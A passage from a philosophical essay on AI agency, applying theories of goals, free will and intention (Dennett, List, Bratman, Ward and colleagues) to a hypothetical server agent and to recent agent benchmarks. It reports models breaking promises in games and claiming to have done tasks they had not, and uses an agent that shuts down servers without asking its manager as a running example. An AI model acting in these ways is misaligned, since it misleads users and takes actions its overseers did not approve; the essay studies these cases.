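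Rosen's work also fits uneasily with enactivism. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that the uncomputability argument treats living systems as if they did not change over time and their material did not matter. Enactivists reject both assumptions, and Jaeger's emphasis on embodiment suggests that he should too. Abramsky and colleagues think that accounting for change over time removes the paradox, because a system can rewrite its rules at one moment and follow the new rules at the next. They see self-modifying algorithms as one promising way to model this.

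### Kauffman and the uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who has written on AI with Jaeger, argues that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver. It can drive screws, open tins of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish, and you can't derive the next use from the known ones by following a rule. Kauffman thinks evolution finds new uses for parts of organisms in the same way, and that an algorithm cannot, because it works with possibilities that somebody has already defined.

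But finding one new use doesn't require a list of all of them. Köhler's chimpanzee had no such list when it raked in fruit with a blanket. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated players at hide-and-seek, and some seekers learned to climb onto a box, move it to the hiders' shelter while standing on it, and get in from the top. The researchers had not known that their simulation allowed this. The simulation's rules had already fixed what boxes could do, as Jaeger could object, but the laws of physics had also fixed what a blanket could do, and the chimpanzee's use of it was still new.

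Kauffman's argument also takes goals for granted. A screwdriver is a tin opener only for someone who wants to open a tin of paint. If machines could never find new uses for things, that would limit their inventiveness but would not show whether they had goals. The hide-and-seek players were inventive, but the researchers gave them their aim.

### Goals that cost an organism its life

Some organisms do things that kill them, which is hard to explain if an organism's goals come from its need to survive. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin. Jaeger answers that most self-sacrifice benefits offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and treats human suicide as an exception.

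Evolution explains why bees sting, since a worker that defends the hive helps close relatives reproduce. But this explanation relies on the history of the bee's ancestors, not on what keeps this bee alive. The bee would be more likely to survive if it flew away. If stinging is still the bee's own goal, then an organism can have goals of its own that don't serve its self-maintenance, and it becomes less clear why a goal that came from training could not belong to a machine.

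Human beings present a similar difficulty, since a political prisoner may go on hunger strike knowing that it could be fatal. Barandiaran and colleagues can deal with this better than Jaeger because they don't think every norm must come from biological survival. People also have networks of habits that sustain one another, and these can have norms of their own. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a philosopher who strives to write well because being a philosopher is part of who they are. The prisoner might likewise refuse food to remain someone who does not give in.

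This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. A smoker who wants to quit is trying to destroy a habit that sustains itself very effectively. One can say that the smoker is protecting a wider identity, perhaps as a good parent, but one can find an identity to fit almost any choice after the fact. Explaining goals through habits also weakens the link between goals and life. If a network of habits can have norms that go against the body's survival, then those norms don't get their authority from metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this, and say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary.

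### Machines that would have to maintain themselves

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger does not meet the conditions. If it fails to get back, it stops, but its parts stay as they are and it works again once someone charges it. It also does not produce or repair its own parts.

An AI agent that paid for its own server would be a harder case. Suppose it earns money by translating documents, and the hosting company will delete its only copy if the agent cannot pay. Its continued existence then depends on what it does. But Barandiaran and colleagues require a network of processes that would each run down without the others. The agent would not be self-producing in this sense, because its stored program would last just as well if the agent did nothing and somebody else paid the bill.

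Jaeger remarks that people can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it as often as they like without affecting how it performs. This distinguishes algorithms from living things less than it seems to, because laboratories keep bacteria frozen for decades and then revive them. But a thawed bacterium has to start maintaining itself again or die, while a reloaded program stays intact without doing anything.

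Some artificial things could meet the conditions in full. Barandiaran and colleagues count even very simple protocells, bubbles of self-renewing chemistry, as clear examples of agents, and chemists are trying to build such protocells. So an artificial system could have goals of its own, provided it was alive or close to it. A colony of robots on the Moon might also meet the conditions if it mined its own metal and made every part it needed, including the computer chips and the machines that make the chips. The colony would wear out if it stopped working, and it would make its own processors, so the point about the reading head would no longer apply. Rosen's defenders would have to say which part of the loop was still missing.

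Nobody is close to building such a colony, and current AI systems do nothing comparable. Jaeger says that a language model will never set its own goals. He is more cautious about artificial agency in general, which he calls extremely unlikely within the present approach to AI. He suggests that artificial general intelligence, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory. The argument from self-maintenance is therefore a reason to deny that present AI systems have goals of their own, but not that machines ever could. Barandiaran and Almendros also leave open the possibility of a genuinely digital form of agency. They add that language models' lack of agency may be a useful safety feature, since a system able to create its own norms could revolt instead of accepting people's commands.

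## Defining agency by how a system is organised

The agent that shut down eleven idle servers does not keep itself alive, so according to the argument from self-maintenance, it has no goals of its own. Daniel Dennett thought instead that the way to find out whether something has beliefs and desires is to assume that it does and see how well we can then predict its behaviour. On his view, what it is made of and how it came to exist do not matter.

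### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work from its physical state and the laws of nature. The design stance is to assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. The intentional stance is to treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it wants, and expect it to act accordingly. A chess player facing a strong program takes this stance. Nobody could follow all its calculations, but the player can expect it to move its queen because it "believes" that a bishop threatens the queen and "wants" to keep it.

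Dennett counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system, and called a system whose behaviour fits such predictions a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). He thought the stance works only where there is a real pattern to find. He imagined Martians who can predict from physics alone how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares. They miss something real unless they also see that quite different movements could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. That description fits someone who takes the stance for convenience,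 but it is weaker than Dennett's own view.

Christian List thinks Dennett's definition still makes agency depend too much on the observer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) keeps Dennett's method but treats its success as evidence of agency. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. Similarly, if we cannot explain a system well without treating it as an agent, we have a reason to think it is one. In List's view, what makes it an agent is its organisation, which lets it act on beliefs and desires. He thinks some firms and courts are organised this way.

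### List's conditions for free will

List says that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. He takes these conditions from ordinary life and the courts. A judge holds someone responsible for a planned crime but not for harm caused while sleepwalking, and does not require that the offender could break the laws of nature or had created their own character.

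Dennett sometimes denied that free will needs alternatives. When Martin Luther refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church, he supposedly said he could do no other, yet we regard his refusal as free. List answers that Luther could have withdrawn it, but only by abandoning values he was not prepared to abandon. List also argues that explaining behaviour by reasons assumes that the agent had options. The manager can sensibly ask why the server agent shut the machines down without checking with someone first only if the agent could have checked.

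This seems to exclude computers, because a program's exact state settles what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose an agent can be in four exact states, and its program contains these two rules:

1 → 3

2 → 4

In states 1 and 2, the agent has the goal of a lower bill and information that eleven servers are idle. The two states differ only in details that a description of its goals and beliefs leaves out. In state 3 it shuts the servers down, and in state 4 it asks the manager first. Each exact state allows only one future, but the agent's goals and beliefs alone leave both futures open. List thinks that choice belongs to this higher level of description, so the possibilities at this level are the ones that matter for free will.

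The same reasoning applies to a tossed coin. Its exact spin settles how it lands, but the description "someone tossed it" leaves both results open. A coin doesn't choose anything, so openness at a higher level cannot be enough for choice. List can say that the coin fails his first condition, because nothing about it calls for an explanation in terms of goals. A sceptic will still object that an agent in state 1 was always going to shut the servers down. But the same would be true of a person with a deterministic brain, and about 60% of professional philosophers in a survey List cites think that free will and determinism are compatible. His argument will do little to satisfy anyone who wants more freedom than compatibilism allows, but it shows that determinism is no reason to deny machines the kind of choice we attribute to ourselves.

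List also does not require unpredictability. He dislikes alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses what he orders.

### Testing the server agent for causal control

According to List, a mental state controls an action if it makes the difference to whether the action happens. Without the state, the person would not have acted, and with it, they would still have acted if the circumstances had been slightly different. For example, a committee member who intends to vote "yes" raises his arm. Without that intention he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would also have raised his arm if the meeting had been in another room.

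Suppose an engineer tries this on two server agents, running each 100 times on copies of the company's network. The counts below are made up.

| What the manager types | Runs in which agent A shuts down the idle servers | Runs in which agent B does |
|---|---|---|
| "List our servers" | 1 | 0 |
| "Cut our computing bill" | 97 | 96 |
| "Reduce what we spend on computing" | 95 | 34 |
| "Our computing costs are too high. Bring them down" | 96 | 9 |

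Both agents pass the first test, because they almost never shut the servers down when nobody has asked them to save money. Only A passes the second, because rewording the request changes what B does even though the aim stays the same. The words "cut" and "bill" therefore explain B's behaviour better than the goal of saving money does.

The experiment varies the manager's instruction, whereas List's tests concern a state of the agent. B may form the goal of a lower bill only when it receives the first wording, and always act on that goal when it has it. The engineer would have to measure goals inside the model to find out. Either way, someone who assumed that B wanted a lower bill would often predict its behaviour wrongly.

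Agent A might still just have a habit of switching things off when people mention saving money. A further test comes from the definition on which Miehling and colleagues base their account of agency. Zachary Kenton and others define agents as systems that would act differently if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. The engineer could tell A that the company has already paid for the eleven servers until next year. Shutting them down would then save nothing, so an agent trying to save money should leave them running.

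In a similar test in 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness. The rats pressed less afterwards, although pressing no longer produced pellets. Rats acting purely from habit would have kept pressing as before.

List's tests also help with Davidson's climber, who loosened his grip because the thought of doing so unnerved him. With the same wish on a calmer day he would have held on, so the wish fails the second test. But a climber who lost his grip every time he had the thought would pass both tests without letting go on purpose. Larry went to Gus's for a haircut, but he might have gone anyway for the cream soda, so his wish for a haircut fails the first test even though it was his reason for going. The tests are therefore better as evidence of acting for a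 reason than as a definition of it.

Martela (2025) claims in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that agents built on language models already meet List's conditions and have "functional free will". His two cases are Voyager, a program that plays the game Minecraft using the language model GPT-4, and the Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. Voyager's makers told it to discover as many different things as possible. It worked out its own steps, stored the instructions for each item it learned to make, and reused them to make harder ones, including diamond equipment. Martela thinks we have to assume that such agents have free will to understand and predict them, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*.

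This is plausible for Voyager, because its plans explain why it looks for one material and ignores another. But variations like those in the table are needed to show that the plans make the difference rather than some feature of the wording. The drone can only illustrate the claim. List is more cautious and sets out what free will in AI would require without asserting that any current system has it. He also dislikes the word "functional", because it suggests a lesser kind of free will.

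### Thermostats and chess programs

List counts a system as an agent only if describing it as one is clearly better than the alternatives, not merely possible, which excludes thermostats. People can say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, "believes" that the room is colder and "decides" to turn on the heating. But a single rule about temperature already predicts everything the thermostat does, so talk of wanting adds nothing.

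List says the same of a chess computer, since one could describe it as a rule that assigns a move to each position. This is less convincing because, as he notes himself, if we can state the rule only by mentioning what the program is trying to maximise, our description still relies on its goal. Dennett was happy to credit chess programs with goals.

List adds that if a system is too complex for people to explain in any other way, we have the same reason to regard it as an agent as we have with human beings. But complexity alone cannot be the reason. Assuming that people and agent A want something helps us predict what they will do, while the same assumption about the weather, which is also very complex, does not improve forecasts.

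### Five dimensions of agency

Thermostats are a problem mainly for people who want a single line between agents and everything else. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung instead uses five dimensions of agency, and a system can score high or low on each. The last column of the table below applies his definitions to the server agent.

| Dimension | What it measures | Bacterium | Plain language model | Server agent |
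|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations | Yes, minimally | Yes, the goal of predicting text | Yes, if it does well on tests like those above |
| Autonomy | Starting to act, and learning, without outside help | Starts by itself | Waits for a prompt | Waits for an instruction, then runs alone |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without someone else's help | Yes | No, it only produces text | Yes, it can stop real servers |
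| Planning | Taking steps now for the sake of later ones | No | Limited | Several steps ahead |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | No | Doubtful | Open |

Goal-directedness comes first, because Dung thinks a system with no goals is not an agent. He interprets minimal goals as Dennett does, but holds that there is more to agency than being predictable in this way. A system is more goal-directed if it represents what its actions lead to and how valuable those results are, as the rats did when they stopped pressing. He calls acting for reasons "intentionality", so here the word means something close to intention.

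On Dung's account, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The server agent plans better than a bacterium, but the bacterium starts acting without being prompted, so neither has more agency overall. An advantage of this account is that people don't have to argue about which of the two is more of an agent. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores very low on efficacy but as high as anyone else on the other dimensions.

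The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks that systems which wait for instructions do not act on their own and are partners that people supervise. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant part of the time. The comparison works for what an agent does once it is running, but not for how it starts, because a hibernating animal wakes up by itself.

Dung assumes that artificial systems could be agents, because otherwise he could not use his account to describe how they differ. This assumption is fair in a tool for comparing systems, but it means that the account cannot be used to argue against someone who thinks that only persons or living things are agents.

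### Beliefs and desires in a simulated town

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled with 25 language-model agents in 2023. Each agent starts with a short description of its job, its relationships and its goals. A program writes what the agent observes into a memory file. The language model rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the memories, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its preparations.

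Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories of belief and desire and conclude that, on most of them, this agent has both. On one popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and the agent acted in this way. On Dennett's theory, we should say the agent wants a party because little else connects its many conversations. Jerry Fodor required more, because he thought beliefs and desires are representations inside the head that have a meaning, cause behaviour, and work roughly as common sense supposes. In Smallville, these representations are English sentences in a file, and they determine what the agent plans.

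Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some theories give a different answer. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that full belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system without experiences would be a borderline believer at best. Someone who defines belief by the detailed workings of the human mind may also deny that these agents have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves doubt that a language model by itself has desires stable enough to make it an agent.

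Their treatment of Fodor is the weakest part of the argument. An English sentence in a file has a meaning because English speakers give it one. The same is true of a sentence in a diary, and a diary has no beliefs. They can reply that the agent's sentences guide its behaviour, whereas a diary does nothing with its sentences. But that reply depends on the causal role of the sentences, so it makes no difference that they are in English.

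Only five of the twelve residents invited to the party came. When the researchers questioned the others, four said they were interested, but they had not planned to go. Like the person who wants clean teeth but stays away from the dentist, these four may have wanted to attend without intending to.

A puppet can also look as if it has beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude puppets by requiring that the explanation of a system's behaviour not depend on someone else's thoughts about that specific behaviour. They therefore deny that companies have beliefs, whereas List accepts that they do. The server agent meets the condition because the manager had no thoughts about those eleven machines.

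But the condition is too strong. The goddess Diana planned Ernie's vote before he existed, so the condition implies that he has no beliefs or desires, although he deliberates like anyone else. A better condition would exclude only systems that someone is steering at the time, as a puppeteer steers a puppet.

### Floridi's agents without minds

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi considers AI systems agents but denies that they have minds. In 2004 he and J. W. Sanders proposed that an agent must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its own state without an outside stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. None of these criteria requires beliefs, desires or consciousness. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore discuss the criteria in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025), but conclude that current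 AI lacks genuine agency because it works within objectives people have programmed in advance.

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, wrote that people have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything. A language model, unlike a sea wave, can learn through training to have better effects. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that Floridi now treats "Artificial Agency" as its own type, distinct from human intentionality and from the purposes of living things. The abstract of a later talk, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, states explicitly that these systems act without any intention.

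Someone who accepts Davidson's account would say that Floridi has stretched the word "agency", because something that intends nothing does not act. Floridi also faces a practical difficulty, because he cannot say that agent A shut down the servers in order to lower the bill. If A leaves prepaid servers running, we could have predicted this from that explanation, because turning them off would save nothing. Floridi would need another explanation that lets us predict it equally well.

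His evidence is also out of date. In 2023 he showed that ChatGPT could not name the only daughter of Laura's mother, but language models now settle open problems in mathematics. He can reply that success without understanding is what he described, but then he needs a reason other than the models' failures to think that they lack understanding.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier wants to reserve the word "agent" for something that actions can be "up to". List's conditions give this phrase a fairly definite meaning. Shutting down the servers is up to the agent if it could have done something else and its own goals and beliefs made the difference.

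### Whether a useful description is a true one

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) objects that we can use the intentional stance to predict a system successfully without showing that its states mean anything to the system itself. If a thermometer reads 22 degrees in a cold room, it has malfunctioned, but it is not mistaken, because it never took the room to be warm. Freire and colleagues point out that people easily see minds where there are none. In the 1960s, users credited the chatbot ELIZA with understanding, although it mostly turned their own statements into questions.

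List's criterion for agency is whether treating a system as a mind best explains its behaviour. ELIZA doesn't meet it, even though people found it natural to treat ELIZA as a mind. Someone who knows the program's few rules will predict its replies better than someone who thinks it cares.

Keshet's objection is harder to answer. List compares agency to gravity, which physicists believe in because they need it to explain what they observe. But engineers also need centres of gravity, and the centre of gravity of a ring is a point in empty space. Dennett himself compared beliefs to centres of gravity and thought they were real in the same modest way. Keshet requires more than this, namely states that have meaning for the one who has them.

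Keshet's case that language models lack such states rests mainly on how they work. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet is right that picking at random is not choosing, and List, who does not base choice on randomness, agrees. But List argues that a correct low-level description of a system does not make a higher-level one false. For example, one can describe a brain as cells exchanging signals, without mentioning reasons, even though people act for reasons.

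Keshet also writes that models learn only from existing text and never sample their own output during training. This is not true of models trained with reinforcement learning, which produce answers, receive scores for them, and so learn from the consequences of what they do. Keshet could reply that these consequences still mean nothing to the model, but that reply returns to Searle's question of whether meaning requires a particular kind of mind.

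### Inconsistent answers

A language model may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another that breaking them is fine. Keshet takes this to show that the model is not committed to either view, since what someone believes should not depend on who is asking.

Following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, List answers that a model's output can differ from what it represents internally. An accurate picture of the world would help a model predict text, so training may produce one even though that isn't the training objective. There is some evidence that this happens. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal record of the board. When they altered the record, the network's predicted moves changed too, so the network was using the record to make its predictions.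 This is evidence that the network has intentionality, but not that it has intentions.

*Agency from a causal perspective* suggests instead that a model which adapts its political answers to each user may be pursuing the same goal throughout, which is to please the user. With enough ingenuity one can find a constant goal behind almost any behaviour, so this suggestion needs a test. For example, if a user says that they enjoy being contradicted, a model that aims to please should start to disagree with them.

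People are inconsistent too. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. Only 22% of another group chose it when told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome. People still credit the participants with wanting to save lives, because so much else that people do shows that they want this. Crediting agent B with wanting a lower bill would require similar evidence from the rest of its behaviour.

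## Intention as commitment to a plan

Someone can want clean teeth without intending to see a dentist, and likewise, evidence that a system wants a lower bill does not show that it intends to get one. The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that a mere desire lacks commitment, and that we should understand intentions as parts of plans.

### What an intention does

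Suppose a technician decides on Monday to replace a failing disk on Friday. The decision settles when to do the job, so the technician stops weighing Friday against Saturday. The technician now has to work out how to do it, which includes ordering a new disk by Wednesday. The decision also rules out conflicting options, such as a Friday training course in another town. The technician would not normally reconsider just because a colleague remarked that Saturday would be slightly quieter, but would reconsider if a power cut were planned for Friday.

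A desire alone does none of this. The technician can rationally want both to replace the disk on Friday and to spend Friday at the coast, but she can't rationally intend both.

Intending is also stricter than aiming. Bratman imagined someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. Trying for both is sensible because it improves the chance of hitting one. But the player cannot sensibly intend to hit both, and has no reason to intend one rather than the other. If a shot succeeds, the player has hit that target on purpose without having intended to hit it. An AI agent that starts two incompatible solutions to a problem to see which one works may be in the same position.

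Bratman thought people need intentions because they have little time to think and have to coordinate with others. If the technician reopened the question every hour, the disk might never arrive, and the accounts department could not plan around the interruption. Bratman accepted that if Friday was a bad choice, having chosen it doesn't make it a better one. He defended sticking to plans by arguing that people do better over time if they habitually reopen questions only when something important changes than if they constantly rethink, even if the habit sometimes leaves them with a poor plan. Critics reply that a good habit can still be unreasonable to follow when you can see that it is doing harm. Bratman can agree, because someone who sees the harm has already begun to reconsider.

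### Persistent goals

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this idea into logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their central notion is a persistent goal, which they define roughly like this:

P-GOAL(p) = BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(later p) ∧ [GOAL(later p) until BEL(p) ∨ BEL(never p)]

A system has a persistent goal that p if it believes that p is not yet true, has chosen a future in which p becomes true, and will keep this goal at least until it believes that p is true or can never be true. The system intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done it and of having believed, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. The condition about belief excludes doing the action by accident.

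A server agent with this kind of goal would keep trying to lower the bill after the manager cancelled the request. Cohen and Levesque called such commitment fanatical. They added a version in which the system may also drop the goal if it stops believing some further condition, such as that the manager still wants a lower bill.

One awkward consequence of the definition is that whether a system intends something now depends on what happens to the goal later. A technician who decides on Monday to replace the disk and forgets about it on Thursday would never have intended to replace it, which can't be right.

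The other concerns side effects. Shutting down servers also makes the server room cooler. If the agent believes this, every future it has chosen contains a cooler room, so the cooler room is among its goals in the logic. Cohen and Levesque answered that this goal need not persist, because the agent would drop it on learning that the shutdown would not cool the room. But if the agent never learns this and the shutdown succeeds, it keeps the goal until it believes the room is cooler, and the cooling meets the definition just as the lower bill does.

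### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

Computer scientists, notably Michael Georgeff and Anand Rao, built Bratman's ideas into software called belief-desire-intention programs. Such a program stores beliefs, goals and a library of plans that programmers have written. Each plan lists the goal it serves, the conditions under which it applies and its steps. Given the goal of lowering a bill and the belief that eleven servers are idle, for example, the program selects a plan that fits and adds it to its current intentions. On every cycle it updates its beliefs and carries out a step. If the step fails, it looks for another plan that serves the same goal.

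In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested how firmly a program of this kind should keep to its plans. They used a simulated grid in which holes appeared and disappeared, and the program scored points by filling them. Programs that finished each plan before reconsidering did better when the grid changed slowly, while programs that frequently reconsidered did better when it changed fast. This supports Bratman's view that we should judge habits of reconsideration by their long-run results.

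Calling a state in such a program an "intention" does not prove that it is one. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and the like, and then credited the programs with understanding. A programmer could rename every "intention" as "G0034" and the program would do exactly the same things. Defenders can reply that the renamed state would still function as an intention, and that Bratman identified intentions by what they do.

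### Telling an intended outcome from a side effect

A more recent definition deals better with side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to burn anyway. So, under this definition, he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

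More exactly, an agent that chose to shut the servers down intended a set of outcomes Y if

E[U | shut down] ≤ E[U | leave on, with Y guaranteed]

and no smaller set would satisfy this. U is the value to the agent of everything that happens, and E is the expected value given the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a lower bill is worth 10 to the server agent, the effort of shutting down the servers costs 1, and nothing else matters to it. Shutting them down is then worth 9.

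| Guaranteed whatever the agent does | Value of leaving the servers on | At least 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| Lower bill | 10 | Yes |
| Cooler room | 0 | No |
| Lower bill and cooler room | 10 | Yes, but the lower bill alone is enough |

The agent therefore intended the lower bill and not the cooler room. It also intended the servers to be off, as a means to the lower bill. If someone else were certain to switch them off, leaving the job alone would be worth 10.

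An agent can also have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose a lower bill and a cooler room were each worth 5, and shutting down the servers were still worth 9. If either outcome were guaranteed, leaving the servers on would be worth only 5, so the agent would still shut them down. If both were guaranteed, leaving them on would be worth 10, so the agent would leave them on. The agent would therefore have intended both outcomes.

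Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision caused that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. So the agent cannot intentionally lower the bill in a month when the hosting company waives all its charges. Their definition is narrower than some legal ones, which also count almost certain side effects as "indirectly" intended. It also assumes that the agent made a decision, so it doesn't explain why Davidson's climber made no decision when nerves loosened his grip.

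Observers can't directly see what a language model values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their test. They guarantee an outcome and watch whether the system changes its behaviour. GPT-4 told a user who feared a heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat it alone. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended chewing an aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. They also apply the test to two programs trained on a video game in which the player runs to a coin. During training, one program had always found the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the far right, so it had not intended to get the coin. The other program had trained with coins in many places, and it changed course.

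A third case shows how hard such tests are to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It is more likely that the user's claim made GPT-4 recognise what the text was or give more weight to avoiding harm.

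The observer's version also covers a very wide range of systems, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the room is certain to be warm anyway, so by this test it intends a warm room. Ward and colleagues say the test fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent. List's criterion for agency would exclude the thermostat. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) instead proposes measuring agency and intention as quantities, so that investigators could work out after an accident how far a system's behaviour was intentional.

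Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. They say their definition covers commitment because the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. But a language model produces each step anew from its input, and the definition doesn't guarantee that step 200 will still serve the aim of step 1.

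### Remembering to act

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right time later. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested it in AI agents with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step the agent had to choose an everyday activity and decide whether any of 81 deferred tasks was due, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment once a slot opened. Some tasks changed or were cancelled during the week, and some depended on information that the agent saw only if it thought to check, for example, its email. The main score penalises both missed tasks and wrong actions:

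F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

An agent that did 60 of the 81 tasks on time and added 20 wrong actions would score about 75%.

Liu and Gabriel compared eight models in eight setups. The models averaged 65.1% in the best setup, which let the agent switch on periodic reminders to check for hidden information. GPT-5.4 did best there, with 79.1%. Even in this setup, agents carried out only half of the tasks they heard about on one day and had to do on another. Agents got at most 47.2% of the changed tasks right in any setup. Automatic reminders every half hour helped agents notice hidden information, but also led to 489 wrong actions across the eight models, compared with 178 in the best setup.

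Models seem to have more trouble acting on an instruction than storing it. *TriggerBench* (2026) reports that they recall information almost perfectly from 100,000 tokens of text when asked, but do much worse when they have to act on it unprompted. Similarly, a person may remember that they meant to buy milk if someone asks, but still forget to stop at the shop.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a record of each pending intention. The record contains the goal, any condition for acting on it, whether the task is single or recurring, and the observations that support it. A one-off intention stays on the list until the agent has acted on it, or until there is evidence that someone has fulfilled or withdrawn it. Such an intention is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal. The program raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's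 score on the same simulated week from 52% to 76%, and cut the share of tasks the model missed from 57% to 25%.

The question is whether the whole agent, including its memory, has intentions. A commitment stored in the agent's records can therefore belong to the agent even if it doesn't belong to the model. In the same way, a technician who relies on a calendar to remember to replace a disk still intends to replace it.

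### Sticking to a plan and giving one up

Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which programming agents built on four models tried to fix software, under eight variations of a plan. Agents with the standard plan solved more problems than agents without one, and periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations of it. Agents with a poor plan did worse than agents with none. This is good evidence that plans affect what these agents do, since a plan that an agent ignored could hardly hurt it. But the need for reminders suggests that the plan affects them less as the work goes on.

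An agent can follow a plan without carrying out every step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) therefore measures the share of still-needed steps that an agent completes, so skipping an obsolete step does not count against the agent. This fits Bratman's view that a commitment should give way when circumstances change enough.

A rational planner also gives up goals that it finds to be impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution, and checked every action against a hidden formal model of the task. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a whole plan in advance, but success fell to at most 40% when the agent had to act step by step. Systems recognised an impossible goal in fewer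 than 10% of the runs that had one. On Cohen and Levesque's definition of commitment, a system that wrongly believes its goal is achievable ought to keep it, so this is a failure of belief rather than of commitment. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

### Promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games. In one game, players announce how many fish they will take from a lake that collapses if the total catch is too large, and then choose in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of the scenarios. They broke their word 72.9% of the time when doing so would benefit them without harming the group, compared with 38.4% when the group would lose. In most cases, the model's written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

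These numbers are weak evidence about commitment, because the researchers assigned the announcements to the models. If somebody else announces that you will take two fish, you have not decided anything, and Bratman's theory gives you no reason to stick to it. Shi and colleagues think that models would probably also break promises they made themselves, but they leave that to later experiments.

In *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the models themselves make the promises. The researchers sent 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" to chatbots that had no tools and ran only when a user wrote to them. Four small open models failed in 45.9% of their replies, promising something they could not do in 37.2% and claiming to have already done it in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, but it also served as the judge. The judge was too strict with the small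 models, but the researchers calculate that, after allowing for this, their failure rate was still at least 31.5%.

A person who knows that they will be asleep at nine cannot intend to phone you at nine. So the small models either had a false picture of their own situation or produced the words of a promise without any intention. When Tang and colleagues told them plainly what they could not do, failures fell to 25.0%, which suggests that a false picture explains a good part of the problem, but it can't explain every failure. When the models had a scheduling tool, they didn't try to use it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. If a person did this, we would say that they forgot to do what the promise required or that they hadn't meant it.

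### Why a purely quantum system cannot be an agent

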